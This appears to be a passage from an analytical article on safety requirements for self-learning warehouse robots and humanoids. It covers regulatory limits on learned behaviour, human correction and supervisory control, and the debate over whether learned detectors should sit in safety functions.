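- The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and area of movement.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or learned rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
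- An independent body has to assess any safety function that relies on self-evolving machine learning.

For the box collector, the simplest way to meet the second requirement would be to use a fixed controller that enforces the excluded zones and the top speed. The manufacturer could then let the policy learn within those limits. This approach is harder to apply if the learned part also locates people, because a change to that part could directly weaken the protection.

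The regulation also covers changes that the manufacturer did not plan. If a warehouse retrains its robots and this creates a new hazard that requires additional protective equipment, the retraining can count as a substantial modification. The company that makes such a modification takes on a manufacturer's legal obligations. A warehouse that wants its robots to learn from local takeovers should therefore ask the manufacturer whether the original risk assessment allowed for such learning.

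When an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisory function, the rules require that function to give the supervisor an accurate view of the machine's operation and warn of dangerous situations. The supervisor may use the function only to stop or start the machine remotely or to move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the area directly or through cameras. The machine must not operate if the function is off. Teaching a robot new skills by remote takeover goes beyond these actions, so a manufacturer would probably have to provide it as a separate mode of control.

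### Should AI carry the safety function?

In EHS Today in July 2026, Michael Bearman argued against using AI in safety functions. MarketScale identifies a man of that name as chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which makes self-driving warehouse vehicles. Bearman accepts that AI can choose routes and adapt to congestion, but he argues that it must never decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker, because nobody can know how a learned system will behave in every situation. He wants the protective layer to follow defined rules that engineers can check.

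The article warns that a humanoid falls when it loses power. Vecna has an interest in this warning because its wheeled vehicles compete with humanoids for warehouse work, but the warning is sound. The article understates how heavy humanoids can be, mentioning weights of up to 150 pounds when Digit 5 weighs about 284.

Bearman argues that the protective layer should be independent of the policy and contain no learned part. The case for independence is stronger. Without it, one mistake can both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the stop. But an independent layer could include a learned part, such as a detection network that has its own sensors and computer and stays frozen while the policy learns. The two networks could still fail together if neither had seen many kneeling people in training.

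Learned detection is also useful because a simple scanner can detect that something is in the way but can't tell a picker from a pallet. If the box collector slows for every object, it may be too slow to be useful. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nobody’s Perfect* (2026) similarly calls AI vision essential for industrial vehicles to distinguish real hazards to pedestrians from the background noise of a busy site. A humanoid also needs learned detection to reach towards boxes without reaching towards people.

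A learned detector that can only add stops can cause delays, but it cannot make the robot less safe than it was with the scanner alone, provided that the added stops are themselves safe. If the detector can cancel the scanner's stop because it has classified an object as a pallet, one wrong classification can injure someone. In the Tempe crash, the car's software first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle. Letting the detector cancel stops is nonetheless more attractive commercially, because it reduces needless stops.

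Agility proposes two conditions for using AI in safety functions. Developers should measure how well a model performs, including how well the system detects its own failures, and monitor it after deployment for new conditions and declining performance. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares AI training data, argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) that people should trust a company that can show how its robots continually learn from unexpected situations and failures. He adds that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has gone wrong earlier in its decisions.

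Both proposals are sensible, but showing that a detector meets the standard expected of conventional safety equipment takes a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence, from operating hours alone, that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 46 times the total hours that Agility's robots had worked by September 2026. Staged tests can replace many of those hours if they include the situations that are difficult for the detector. But if the company retrains the detector after a failure, as Cass recommends, the earlier hours no longer count fully as evidence for the new version.
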